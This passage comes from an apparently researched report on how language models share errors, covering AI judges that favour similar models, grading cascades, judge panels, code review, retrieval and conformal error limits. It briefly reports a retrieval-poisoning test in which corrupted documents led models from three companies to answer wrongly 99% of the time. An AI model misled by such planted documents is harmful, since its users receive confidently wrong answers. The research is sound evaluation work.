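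The nearly identical models text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 are an extreme case. As a judge, either would have scored the other above 99%, even though both were wrong on about 22% of all questions.

### Judges that favour similar models

Most AI judges read an answer and decide whether it is right without first answering the question separately. Goel and colleagues tested judges of this kind with 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without their answer options. They gave each question to 39 models twice, once with the options and once without. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge on CAPA, the measure of overlapping mistakes.

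When Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, it marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. It ranked Qwen2.5-7B higher even though that model was less accurate on the multiple-choice version, where it was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

On average, the scores a judge gave the models had a correlation of 0.84 with their similarity to the judge. Part of that correlation is legitimate, because an accurate judge tends to resemble accurate models, which deserve high scores. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations for the nine judges fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, and all remained statistically significant. The effect tended to be weaker for larger judges.

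They controlled for accuracy on the multiple-choice version, but the judges graded free text. A model might be better at one than the other, so the control is imperfect. The experiment also cannot show whether a judge accepts a wrong answer because it has learned the same falsehood or because it favours text that resembles its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favoured models from their own family in all four families it tested, and it links much of the effect to the probability the judge model assigns to the text. That fits the second explanation, although both models would also assign a high probability to a shared falsehood.

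### A direct test of a grading cascade

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, by Rao and Callison-Burch, tests directly whether shared errors limit a cascade. Its first stage is a decision model, a cheap grader that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch ran the main tests in September 2026 with TypeSafe's Jev, and in October added Perplexity's Decider, a 27-billion-parameter model with public weights.

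The second stage was GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all language models from their makers' fast, lower-priced tiers. These models reason before giving a verdict, so they might make different mistakes from a model that only outputs probabilities.

All the graders judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, such as an essay and its grammar. The texts came from seven public benchmarks with human ratings, which Rao and Callison-Burch divided into nine panels. In two panels, chemistry answers and health chatbot replies, the graders decided only whether a text met each criterion. The other seven mostly used graded scales and covered essays, dialogue, assistant replies and long answers to everyday questions.

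The cheap graders did well on their own. Jev's accuracy differed significantly from a language model's in only 8 of 27 comparisons, and Jev was more accurate in four of those. The Decider led in 8 comparisons and trailed in 5. Grading everything cost about six cents with Jev and 29 to 325 times as much with the language models.

To find out whether the graders shared errors, Rao and Callison-Burch counted how often a language model repeated the decision model's wrong verdict. If every grader is too strict, their errors would often match by chance, so the baseline accounts for this. For example, if Jev grades an essay's grammar at level 2 and the human label is level 3, the expected chance that Gemini repeats the mistake is the share of other essays labeled 3 for grammar that Gemini grades 2. This baseline is more demanding than one that assumes errors fall evenly across the wrong options.

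The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each panel with graded scales, 84 in all, and got a verdict on each from the three language models. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with 47.9% expected. More expensive models from the same three makers still repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

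A cascade keeps these confident verdicts, but escalating Jev's would have corrected almost none of them.

### What the grading cascades gained

A cascade can beat its second model only through the verdicts that the first model keeps:

cascade accuracy − second model's accuracy = share kept × (first model's accuracy − second model's accuracy, both on the kept verdicts)

The best Jev cascade on the health panel kept 270 of Jev's 406 verdicts and escalated the rest to Gemini. Among the kept verdicts, Jev was right and Gemini wrong on 18, while Gemini was right and Jev wrong on 10. That net gain of eight correct verdicts gave the cascade an accuracy of 81.5%, two points above Gemini alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

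The table gives the largest gain on any of the nine panels, in percentage points over the best single grader. The "hindsight" columns use the confidence threshold that turned out best on the same verdicts. For the "held-out" columns, the researchers chose the threshold and the graders on half the texts and measured the gain on the other half.

| Second-stage models | Jev first, hindsight | Jev first, held-out | Decider first, hindsight | Decider first, held-out |
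|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast tier, one criterion at a time | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Fast tier, whole rubric at once | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Fast tier, high reasoning effort | 2.7 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Higher tier, against the best grader of either tier | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Most panels had worse results than this. In the main runs, the held-out Jev cascades did worse than the best single grader on six of the nine panels. With higher-tier models, one cascade beat the best grader in its comparison by 3.7 points, but that grader was weak, and Gemini 3.8 Flash alone would have beaten the cascade.

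The Decider's cascades gained little for a different reason. On six of the nine panels, the Decider was already the most accurate grader in at least one of the ways the researchers asked it for a verdict. On ELLIPSE, a panel of essays by learners of English, a cascade that started with the Decider beat its second model by 17.4 points because the Decider was much better than that model. The Decider alone would have done better still. Gemini was right on only 9.4% of the essay verdicts that the Decider got wrong, so it could correct few of the Decider's errors.

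In the main runs, a cascade tuned to match the best language model cost less than half as much as that model on seven panels with Jev first and on six with the Decider first. With Jev first, the cascade cost 16% to 48% as much on six panels and lost 0.2 to 1.8 points of accuracy there. Shared errors make these savings possible, because skipping a call that would only repeat a mistake does not lower accuracy.

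Rao and Callison-Burch also counted the graded-scale verdicts that Jev and the three fast language models all got wrong. The share was 17% to 32% on six panels. On ELLIPSE it was 64%, so even a perfect router could have matched the human label on only 36% of the essay verdicts.

### How far to trust the human ratings

All these figures count a verdict as wrong when it differs from a human label, and many of the labels are debatable. Of Jev's 84 most confident errors, 72 came from panels that published several people's ratings, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those. Some of the repeated errors may therefore be reasonable verdicts on disputed cases.

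Some labels look plainly mistaken. One answer in the benchmark included the false claim that LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes. They are liquid-crystal displays with LED backlights. Two of three human raters called the answer entirely accurate. All three language models pointed out the false claim and were scored as wrong.

In other cases, the raters seem to have followed conventions that the written criteria leave out. Raters trained on learner essays know how many mistakes such essays usually contain, while a model has only phrases like "some errors" to guide it. Human raters put 36% of the ELLIPSE verdicts in the top two of five levels, while Jev and the three language models each put at most 4.2% there. This shared strictness explains most of the repeated errors on that panel. Across all of Jev's ELLIPSE errors, repeats exceeded the baseline by only 8.6 points,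 compared with 19 to 34 points on the other panels with graded scales.

The health panel is stronger evidence that the graders share real mistakes. The researchers examined 12 of Jev's confident errors there, and the physicians who supplied the labels were unanimous on 11. The language models repeated Jev's verdict in 32 of 36 cases, where 10 were expected.

The Decider is an exception on ELLIPSE. It matched the labels up to 51.0% of the time, about as often as the human raters matched each other (51.4%), and the language models repeated its confident errors no more often than the baseline predicts. Nothing in its published training data explains this. A cascade would still not have helped, because the language models were wrong in all 36 of their verdicts on those errors. In 20 of those verdicts, the language models placed the essay even further below the human label than the Decider had.

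The study included only two decision models, and their training may cause their errors to overlap with the language models' errors. The Decider's training code uses a close relative of GPT-5.6 Luna to label some examples. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data.

### Panels of AI graders

Developers often ask several AI judges and take the majority verdict. In the study of decision models, the median verdict of the three language models was never significantly more accurate than the best single grader, and it repeated 82 of Jev's 84 most confident errors.

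By the earlier variance formula for correlated estimates, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* applied this to five open models, each prompted in two ways, that chose the better of two responses. The average correlation between these ten judges was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones.

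Treating ten such votes as ten separate pieces of evidence can change a study's conclusion. In repeated samples of 100 response pairs on one type of task, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference between two sets of responses 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

The same study tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the formula, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

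A small number of wrong labels could produce the same pattern. Suppose 5% of the reference labels were wrong and each judge independently made a real mistake on 3.3% of the pairs. Each judge would then disagree with the labels 8% of the time, and the errors of any two would correlate at 0.56. The researchers flipped up to 10% of the labels at random for the ten weaker judges, and the correlation hardly changed. But those judges erred on more than a third of the pairs, so mislabelled pairs made up a small part of their errors. To find out whether wrong labels explain the correlation among the three strong judges, someone would have to read the pairs that all three missed.

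When the researchers combined six strong judges with five weak ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates, adjusted for how much people disagreed on each item, would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the majority vote was 2.5 and 6.5 points less accurate than the best single model.

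All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9%). More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost to correlated errors. Some of the shared errors may reflect a difference between the models and the labels in what counts as a contradiction, since over half of the wrong answers on items that all nine models missed were "contradiction". People also disagreed on many of the items, so the results may overstate the problem for clearer questions.

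Repeated votes from one model help even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes from the same small Qwen3 model. With the smallest version, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### Models that review other models' work

Code review is a natural place to use a second model, because the first often writes more code than anyone has time to read. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from the same model family will miss the errors the first model missed, especially if it has no specification to check the code against. The argument is theoretical and includes no measurements.

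In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured how much reviewers' findings overlap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Song had the same model review them in a fresh session and compared its findings with those of GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

Two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. In the main comparison, one review by Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, while two Claude reviews found 64.

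Claude and GPT-5.4 still missed 65 of the same errors, while independent reviewers with the same success rates would both have missed about 54. The Pearson correlation between their misses works out to 0.31, lower than the 0.62 for the two Qwen models that answered multiple-choice questions.

Part of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also found little or no benefit from showing the outside reviewers the original request. This result does not support the argument about specifications, though a request is usually much less detailed than a specification.

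The experiment has serious weaknesses. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three sets of reviews, and the main comparison used the set with 56. A program matched the findings to the planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Song also could not verify the records of Claude's reviews against the original output. Above all, Claude planted these errors deliberately. The experiment did not test errors that a model makes because it has learned something false, which may be harder for the same model to find.

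Models that review code can also raise the same kinds of false alarm. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked five models whether programs met their requirements. The same four kinds of nonexistent fault, including logic errors and requirements that the task never set, accounted for most of each model's false alarms. This doesn't show that the models rejected the same programs.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

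A model can also supervise another by labelling its training examples. This matters most if AI systems become better than people at a task, because their supervisors will then be weaker than they are. In the experiment described earlier, Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, and the students picked up both knowledge and errors from their teachers. The researchers also tested whether students learn more from a teacher that makes different mistakes.

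The 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks required 180 training runs. The weak models began ahead of the strong ones because they had already trained on correct labels. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
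| Oracle choosing between the weak supervisor and the model in the row above | 89.2% |

The student model became more accurate than the weak supervisor that trained it. Earlier researchers had treated the accuracy of a strong model trained on correct labels as the student's upper limit. Goel and colleagues estimated a higher limit, 89.2%, because the weak supervisor correctly answers some questions that even this strong model gets wrong. Their estimate is the oracle ceiling for these two models, and a trained student can in principle exceed it.

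Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects the accuracy gap between the two models, because a much more accurate supervisor has more to teach and also tends to differ more from the student. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation weakened to −0.35. It was still statistically significant, but similarity accounted for only about 12% of the remaining variation in how much students improved.

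Goel and colleagues do not claim that similarity causes the smaller gains. Testing this would require making a supervisor less similar to its student without making it less accurate, which they describe as an open problem. The relationship might be weaker or stronger on open-ended tasks, where the supervisor and student could be wrong in different ways.

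## What still helps when models share errors

When two models fail on the same requests, choosing between their answers cannot help. An operator can still replace the second model, bring in information that neither model had, or withhold doubtful answers. To decide which is worthwhile, the operator first has to know how the models' errors overlap on real requests.

### Choosing the second model for its rescues

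A cascade uses the second model only on escalated requests, but operators often choose that model for its overall accuracy. A better test is to run the small model and each candidate on the same labelled sample, apply the router, and count how many of the escalated requests both models get right, only the small model gets right, only the candidate gets right, and both get wrong.

Suppose the small model is right on 70% of 1,000 sampled requests and the router escalates 250. The table compares two hypothetical candidates that cost the same.

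| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 1,000 requests | 82% | 79% |
| Rescues among the 250 escalated | 95 | 120 |
| Harms among the 250 escalated | 20 | 25 |
| Cascade accuracy | 77.5% | 79.5% |

B makes the better cascade even though A is more accurate overall, because A's advantage is on requests that the cascade never sends it. At one cent per call, the 250 calls cost $2.50, or 3.3 cents per additional correct answer with A and 2.6 cents with B. Escalation is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth more than that.

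The sample has to be large enough to tell the candidates apart. Here the 95% interval for the gain is about 5.4 to 9.6 points with A and 7.2 to 11.8 with B. These intervals overlap, so the operator should compare A and B directly on the requests where their results differ, or label more requests.

The same reasoning applies to forecasting. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

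*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes a similar test for hospitals that want a language model to check clinicians. The hospital records each clinician's diagnosis before showing the model's, runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, and scores both against a reference standard. In the paper's worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 8.0% of cases, only the model on 6.0%, and both on 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, so the overlap is 2.1 times as high as independence would predict.

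They suggest that a hospital could reject a model if the overlap exceeds, say, 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. By their own calculation, even a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. The rule could also reject a useful model, because some overlap is normal whenever some cases are harder than others. In the example, the model is right on 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong. The counts of rescues, harms and joint failures are a better basis for the decision than the ratio.

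### Reading the questions that both models miss

Before treating the joint failures as a limit, someone should read them, because different causes need different remedies.

| Cause of the joint failure | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer key or overly strict grader | Correct the grading and count again |
| Missing document, or a fact newer than the training data | Retrieval |
| Ambiguous request | Ask the user what they meant |
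| Faulty calculation or code | Run it, or check a proof |
| A falsehood that both models have learned | A trusted source or an expert |

The hardest questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* include several of these. Besides the question with the missing document already mentioned, another depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that the researchers judged too recent for the models' training data. Retrieval could supply those texts, but choosing a different one of the fifteen models would not.

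*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025) examined programming tasks that models consistently failed. On one hard benchmark, many of these tasks had vague instructions but strict tests, so a model could pass only if its assumptions happened to match the tests.

### Retrieval, execution and proof

The ceiling of 1 − β applies to systems that return one of the models' answers. If new information lets a system correct a share v of the joint failures without making any right answers wrong, the ceiling becomes 1 − β(1 − v). In the invented example, β is 14%, so correcting half of the joint failures would raise the ceiling from 86% to 93%.

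Retrieval is the most common way to add information. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether it can correct an error that a model makes every time. They asked Qwen3-8B each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of those (13.4%). They then had the model write search queries for evidence against its own answer, retrieved documents from a medical collection, and asked it eight more times with the documents in the prompt.

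Across three benchmarks, the majority answer changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time when it was wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of the time when it was right. Control tests on MedQA suggest that the content of the documents caused the changes. When the model was told to challenge the consensus but given no documents, none of the 746 majority answers changed, and irrelevant documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones.

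Even so, retrieval left most of the errors in place. With the opposing documents and a neutral instruction, the majority changed on 12.0% of the wrong MedQA answers and 3.6% of the right ones. Because there were far more right answers, these rates correspond to 12 wrong answers and about 23 right ones. A system that always adopted the new majority would probably lose accuracy. A changed answer is more useful as a reason to send the question to a person.

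Retrieval can also create shared errors. In one test in *TriShieldRAG* (2026), an attacker had corrupted all the retrieved documents, and models from three companies were wrong 99% of the time and largely agreed with one another.

Running code gives evidence of what a program does, but someone still has to know what it should do. If a model misreads the task and writes both the program and its tests, the program can pass every test and still be wrong. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that having a second AI agent write the tests reduces this risk only if that agent does not adopt the first one's interpretation, for instance by reading its code.

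Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect with five models and three programming benchmarks. They collected programs that ran but gave wrong results, excluding those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference. Independent tests still missed three quarters of the faults, though the researchers had chosen faults that were hard to detect.

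A program can run without an error message and still be wrong. In *CausalVerify* (2026), models wrote code to estimate causal effects from data. Kimi's code ran in 45 of 100 scenarios but failed the correctness check in 35 of those. Claude Sonnet's code passed the check 98% of the time when it ran, so a successful run is much stronger evidence of correctness for some models than for others.

Formal proof checking gives stronger evidence because the checker verifies every step of an argument that a program meets a written specification. It rejects an invalid proof even when both models share the misconception behind it. The weak point is the specification, because a model that misunderstands the request can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

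*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tries to reduce that risk by having models write the specification in two deliberately different formal languages and checking whether the two versions mean the same thing. Compared with using two versions in one language, this lowered the rate of matching wrong specifications from 25.2% to 21.9% on one benchmark and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another. The second reduction is substantial, but most of the shared errors remained on the first benchmark.

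Some questions need a measurement. If two models give the same wrong weight for a parcel, a scale will settle it.

### People who answer before seeing the model's answer

People can correctly answer a request that both models get wrong, and their errors overlap less with a model's errors than a second model's do. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items, including factual claims, plans by AI agents and possibly deceptive answers. The most common answer among three workers was right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the workers were right on 12.7% of items and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%.

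The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. On the test items, pairing either model with people gave a ceiling of 78.1% to 79.1%, while pairing the two models gave 74.9%.

The advantage shrank when the workers saw suggestions from a model. In one condition, they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short explanation. On items Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for workers without help. On items Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help. A second type of assistance, which used Gemini, showed the same pattern. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish that the assistance caused the difference.

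Across 260 configurations, automatically choosing between the human and model answers scored an average of 0.3 points below the better single source, even with the best routing rule for each configuration. Low error correlation therefore only creates room for improvement, and choosing the right answer remains as hard as it is between two models.

Results from crowd workers may not apply to experts, but the few results on experts are also mixed. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of fine-tuned models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 research pitches in management. The models and the experts were both right on 24 pitches, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. The experts could have raised the models' accuracy of 62.9% by at most 14.6 percentage points. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*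 (2026) found no gain from combining the predictions of the best human expert and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a contest to predict how new ventures would do.

Larger groups may benefit more from including people. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) reports that adding more language models to a group mostly created redundancy, while replacing some of them with people let the group correct more errors.

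In medicine, too, it matters whether the clinician or the model answers first. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% when it answered first. They also cite a randomised trial in which wrong recommendations from a model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 points. They recommend that clinicians record a judgement before seeing the model's, and that a second clinician decide cases where the first clinician and the model disagree.

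### Why agreement cannot certify an answer

Experts are too expensive to use for every request, so many systems need a rule for which answers to trust. Agreement-based cascading uses agreement among several cheap models as that rule. In *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2025) tested a version that starts with three models of eight or nine billion parameters. If a large enough share of them give the same answer, the cascade returns it. Otherwise the request goes to three larger models and, if those disagree, to Llama 3.1 405B, which cost about 17 to 50 times as much per token as the first-stage models.

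The method needs no trained router, and it cost 2 to 25 times less per token than the other cascades in the comparison at similar accuracy. Its accuracy guarantee depends on a "safe" deferral rule, which accepts a wrong answer on at most a small share ε of all requests. With such a rule, the cascade's error rate can exceed the large model's by at most ε. Kolawole and colleagues, who use this term, acknowledge that a safe rule may not exist for a given set of models.

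Shared errors are one reason an agreement threshold might not bring the error rate ε low enough. Suppose the three small models give the same wrong answer on 5% of requests. Even a rule that requires all three to agree accepts those answers, so no threshold brings ε below 5%.

Testing the rule on labelled examples can reveal shared errors, but a small test can miss them. Kolawole and colleagues set their thresholds with about 100 examples. If a rule accepts no wrong answers in 100 examples, its true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be as high as 3%.

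In the medical results, unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, 17.7% and 22.3% on two other benchmarks, and 79.0% on a set of expert-level questions. These were repeated answers from one model, and separate models would probably agree on fewer errors.

### Setting a limit on accepted errors

Conformal methods use labelled examples to limit how often a system errs, without assuming that its confidence scores are accurate. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) applies them to sets of answers. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times and picks A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. Each option's score is the share of answers that did not choose it, which is 0.375 for A and 0.75 for B. The method uses labelled questions to set a cut-off so that, at least 90% of the time, the correct option scores below it. If the cut-off is 0.5, only A scores below it, so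 the cascade accepts A. If the cut-off is 0.8, both A and B score below it, so the cascade escalates the question.

If each stage's set of candidate answers misses the correct one at most a share α of the time, a cascade of K stages accepts a wrong answer on at most Kα of requests. For two stages and an α of 10%, the limit is 20%. The sets missed the correct answer on 13.0% of questions in one medical benchmark, which is above α but within the limit. On two hard benchmarks, the smaller Llama model never narrowed the options to one, so the cascade escalated every question and saved nothing.

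Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, introduced a method that certifies each stage separately. (This is a different Sun from the one who studied attacks on cascades.) It limits the share of all requests on which the cascade accepts a wrong answer. Because each request can be accepted at only one stage, the stages' shares add up to the total. The method has five steps:

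1. Choose the total limit, α, before looking at any results.
2. On one set of labelled requests, construct several candidate cascades. Each has fixed confidence thresholds and divides α among its stages.
3. On a second set, choose the candidate with the lowest cost per unit of accuracy.
4. On new labelled requests for each stage, run the whole cascade and count the wrong answers that the stage accepts. If there are m among n requests, calculate (m + 1)/(n + 1).
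5. Use the cascade only if this figure is within the limit for every stage. Otherwise, switch to a fallback policy chosen in advance.

The test adds one to both the number of accepted wrong answers and the number of requests, which treats the next request as a certain error. On MMLU, the first stage accepted 81 wrong answers among 318 requests, so its adjusted rate was 82/319 = 25.7%. The first stage passed because this was below the limit of 26.3%.

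This guarantees that, averaged over possible certification samples and future requests, the share of accepted wrong answers is at most α. It does not limit the error rate for a particular request, subject or group of users. It also doesn't cover answers that the cascade returns when no stage is confident enough to accept one. To cover every delivered answer, an operator has to send those requests to a person or decline to answer them.

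The limits in the experiments were very loose. The main results use a limit (α) of 45%, and the lowest limit at which the method passed was 30% to 40%, depending on the benchmark. On all three benchmarks, the middle model alone was also cheaper and more accurate than the certified cascade. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, for example, the middle model scored 86.7% and the cascade scored 75.3%.

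The error limit covers shared errors, because the method compares every accepted answer with its label, but the method doesn't correct them. If both models give confident wrong answers to 9% of requests, a cascade that accepts those answers cannot meet a 5% limit, however it divides the budget.

### What happens when the requests change

The guarantee requires the labelled and future requests to be *exchangeable*, meaning the next request is as likely to be hard as any request in the sample. Suppose a cascade accepts wrong answers on 2% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. If 10% of the labelled requests are hard, it accepts wrong answers on 6.8% of them overall. If the share of hard requests then rises to 40%, the overall rate becomes 21.2%, even though the models and thresholds are the same.

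The assumption seems to have failed in the study's MMLU test. The cascade accepted wrong answers on about 40% of the certification requests but only 16.7% of the 300 test requests. Samples of this size from the same source would hardly ever differ so much. This shift lowered the error rate, but a shift the other way would have broken the limit.

Dou and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating when requests change. The medical study calibrated each benchmark separately because its method could not certify any questions, at any limit, when two benchmarks were combined.

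That method, called ProbeGuard, withholds some unanimous answers. It combines how often the model keeps its answer after reading opposing documents with how well its eight explanations support one another. With an error limit of 15%, it answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions and was wrong on 9.0% of those. A 15% limit is a weak test, though, because the unanimous answers were already wrong only 13.4% of the time. With a 10% limit, it could answer 22% of the questions, with an error rate of 6.5%, but only after the researchers had added more labelled questions. The withheld questions would go to a clinician.

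### Random checks of accepted answers

A certified limit can become outdated, and a cascade's ordinary logs don't show when that happens. Operators can find out by having people check a random sample of the answers users received. The sample has to include high-confidence answers and answers on which the models agreed, because reviewing only disagreements and low-confidence answers would miss the errors that both models make confidently.

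In the invented example, 12% of the answers on which both models agree are wrong. Someone who checked 50 of the agreed answers at random would find six errors on average. The chance of finding none is 0.88⁵⁰, or about 0.2%, so even a small audit would almost certainly reveal a problem this large.

Small audits often miss rare errors. If 1% of agreed answers are wrong, the chance that 50 checks find no errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. It takes 299 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An audit of 50 that finds no errors shows only that the error rate is probably below 5.8%.

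Measuring the error rate takes more checks than detecting a problem. Six errors in 50 checks are consistent with a true rate from about 4.5% to 24%. An operator who cares most about certain requests, such as medical ones, can check more of those and weight the results by how common each type of request is.

The person doing the audit should answer before seeing the models' answers. A third model would be cheaper than a person, but it might approve the errors the audit is meant to find.

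An operator who also runs both models on the sampled requests can update the counts of rescues, harms and joint failures. Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating these counts while the system is in use and treating a rise in joint failures, or a fall in the errors that the model catches, as a warning. Because a new version of a model can be more accurate on average but work less well with the other model, they would require a new audit after any major update. They would also name people with the authority to pause the system.

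### Training models to make different mistakes

In principle, a developer could train the small model to fail on different requests from the large one. There is little direct evidence that this works, and little evidence about how much it reduces accuracy. But one can calculate from the four outcomes what such training would have to achieve.

Lower error correlation is the wrong target because it can fall without reducing the number of questions both models get wrong. Suppose training made the invented small model fail on 60 of the 660 questions that both models now get right. The Pearson correlation between the models' errors would fall from 0.49 to 0.41, but both models would still fail on the same 140 questions, so the cascade's accuracy ceiling would stay at 86%. The small model's accuracy would drop from 70% to 64%, and the large model would have to correct 60 more of its answers to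 make up for the loss.

The ceiling rises only if the small model learns to answer questions that the large one gets wrong. That can be worthwhile even if the small model becomes less accurate overall. If its accuracy fell to 66% but joint failures fell from 14% to 11%, the ceiling would rise to 89%, with 230 rescues and 70 harms per 1,000 requests, compared with 160 and 40 before. The cascade would have to escalate more requests, and its router would have to avoid more harms, so with a weak router the cascade could become less accurate despite the higher ceiling.

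A more modest aim would be for the models to give different wrong answers when both fail. This need not reduce accuracy, because the small model's answer was wrong anyway. Errors that would otherwise go unnoticed would then show up as disagreements that a person could review, though the best accuracy that routing can reach would stay the same.

Programs that fail on different inputs can still share an underlying fault, so superficial variety is not enough. Nogueira and colleagues therefore call for methods that vary how models reason about a problem.

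To check whether penalizing a small model for repeating the large model's errors lowers its accuracy, a developer could train the same small model with and without the penalty, then compare accuracy and how often both models fail on new questions. If the developer reported only the correlation between the two models' errors, a small model that had simply become less accurate would look like a success.
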